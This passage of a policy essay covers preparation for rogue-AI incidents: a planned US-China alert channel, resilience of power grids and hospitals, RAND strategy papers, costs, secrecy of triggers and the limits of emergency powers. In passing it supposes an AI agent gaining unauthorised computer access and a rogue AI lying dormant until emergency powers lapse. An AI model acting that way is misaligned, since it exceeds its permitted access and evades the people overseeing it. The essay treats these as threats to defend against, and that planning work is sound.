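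In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggested that an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country might be one trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce earlier alerts, but far more of them.

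In mid-November 2026, public statements still did not specify who would staff the U.S.-China channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Existing channels between the two countries have failed when tension was high. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

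Chatham House (2026) suggests that real cooperation may become possible only after a crisis, and cites the Chernobyl accident of 1986 as a precedent. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which has been useful since. Chatham House proposes that existing bodies such as the Financial Stability Board extend their crisis arrangements to AI, so that governments don't have to wait for new treaties. This could work for a financial shock, but no international body has a comparable role in dealing with a rogue AI in a data centre.

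### Slower damage

In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The power companies sent crews to the substations to operate the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. The attackers still had some control over the companies' computers but could do little with it once the companies had stopped using them.

Other countries could lose this ability without noticing. Manual controls need maintenance and trained staff, and a company can save money on both by automating its substations. A disconnected system also needs supplies. A hospital running on a generator can treat patients only until its fuel or medicine runs out. Players in every RAND run wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care, in case attackers had damaged the originals too badly to recover.

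Gruetzemacher distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. He argues for investing immediately in resilience against the second kind, because no response would restore control after the attack.

Two RAND papers from 2026 base national strategies on the same idea. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) start from the arrangements that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to strengthen its AI industry against attack and prepare to counter AI-enabled weapons, however fast AI progresses. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack first or to race recklessly.

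Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats resilience as a source of economic advantage. He expects damaging AI incidents to become normal because AI agents are joining systems too complex and tightly connected for anyone to foresee every failure. If one country gains 10 units a year from AI but loses four to incidents, and another starts two years later with the same gains but loses only one, the second catches up six years after the first began and then pulls ahead. This gives firms a reason to prepare even if they consider a rogue AI far-fetched. The argument is weaker as a reason to prepare for rare catastrophes, because a firm that skimps on preparation may do better every year until one happens.

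### Cost, secrecy and emergency powers

Some critics doubt that the threat justifies much expense. Townhall's article on the new task force dismisses many claims about imminent rogue-AI attacks as science-fiction anxieties. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, argue that leaders have to be ready to adapt whether they expect much or little from AI, because crises usually come before they agree. Whether the expense is justified also depends on which preparations it funds. If a national outage would cost $500 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year, backups that halved the damage would save an average of $2.5 billion a year. Backups would also help after storms and ordinary cyberattacks, whereas a team trained to analyse rogue AI models would have fewer other uses.

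The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) supports resilience but warns against using it to excuse preventable risks. An AI company might prefer that hospitals and power stations pay to protect themselves from its mistakes.

Deciding how much of the plan to keep secret is harder. Attackers could exploit any thresholds a government publishes, and an AI system may have been trained on them. If the government keeps them secret, hospitals and companies cannot rehearse their part, and outsiders cannot check whether the plan is sensible. The ten federal practices are public, and anyone may share them. In the European exercises, officials debated whether to share intelligence on threats only with trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries. A reasonable compromise would be to publish who decides, what powers they have and how long those powers last, but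 keep the sensors and exact triggers secret.

Civil liberties groups worry about the powers themselves. In 2010 three US senators proposed letting the president declare a cyber emergency and order the operators of critical infrastructure to take protective measures. Opponents called it an internet kill switch. The sponsors later added a ban on shutting down the internet, but the bill never became law. A 1934 law lets the president close wire communications in wartime or under threat of war, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers the internet. Players in two of the RAND runs raised similar concerns about building shutdown switches into large numbers of products. Whoever controlled the switches could also use them against a protest.

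Expiry dates are the usual safeguard against emergency powers that outlast the emergency. They are less suitable here, since a rogue AI could lie dormant until the powers lapsed. A legislature could instead vote on renewal every few weeks, after independent experts had examined the evidence that the threat remained. Those experts would need access to the evidence from the first day, so a law guaranteeing it would have to be passed before the crisis.
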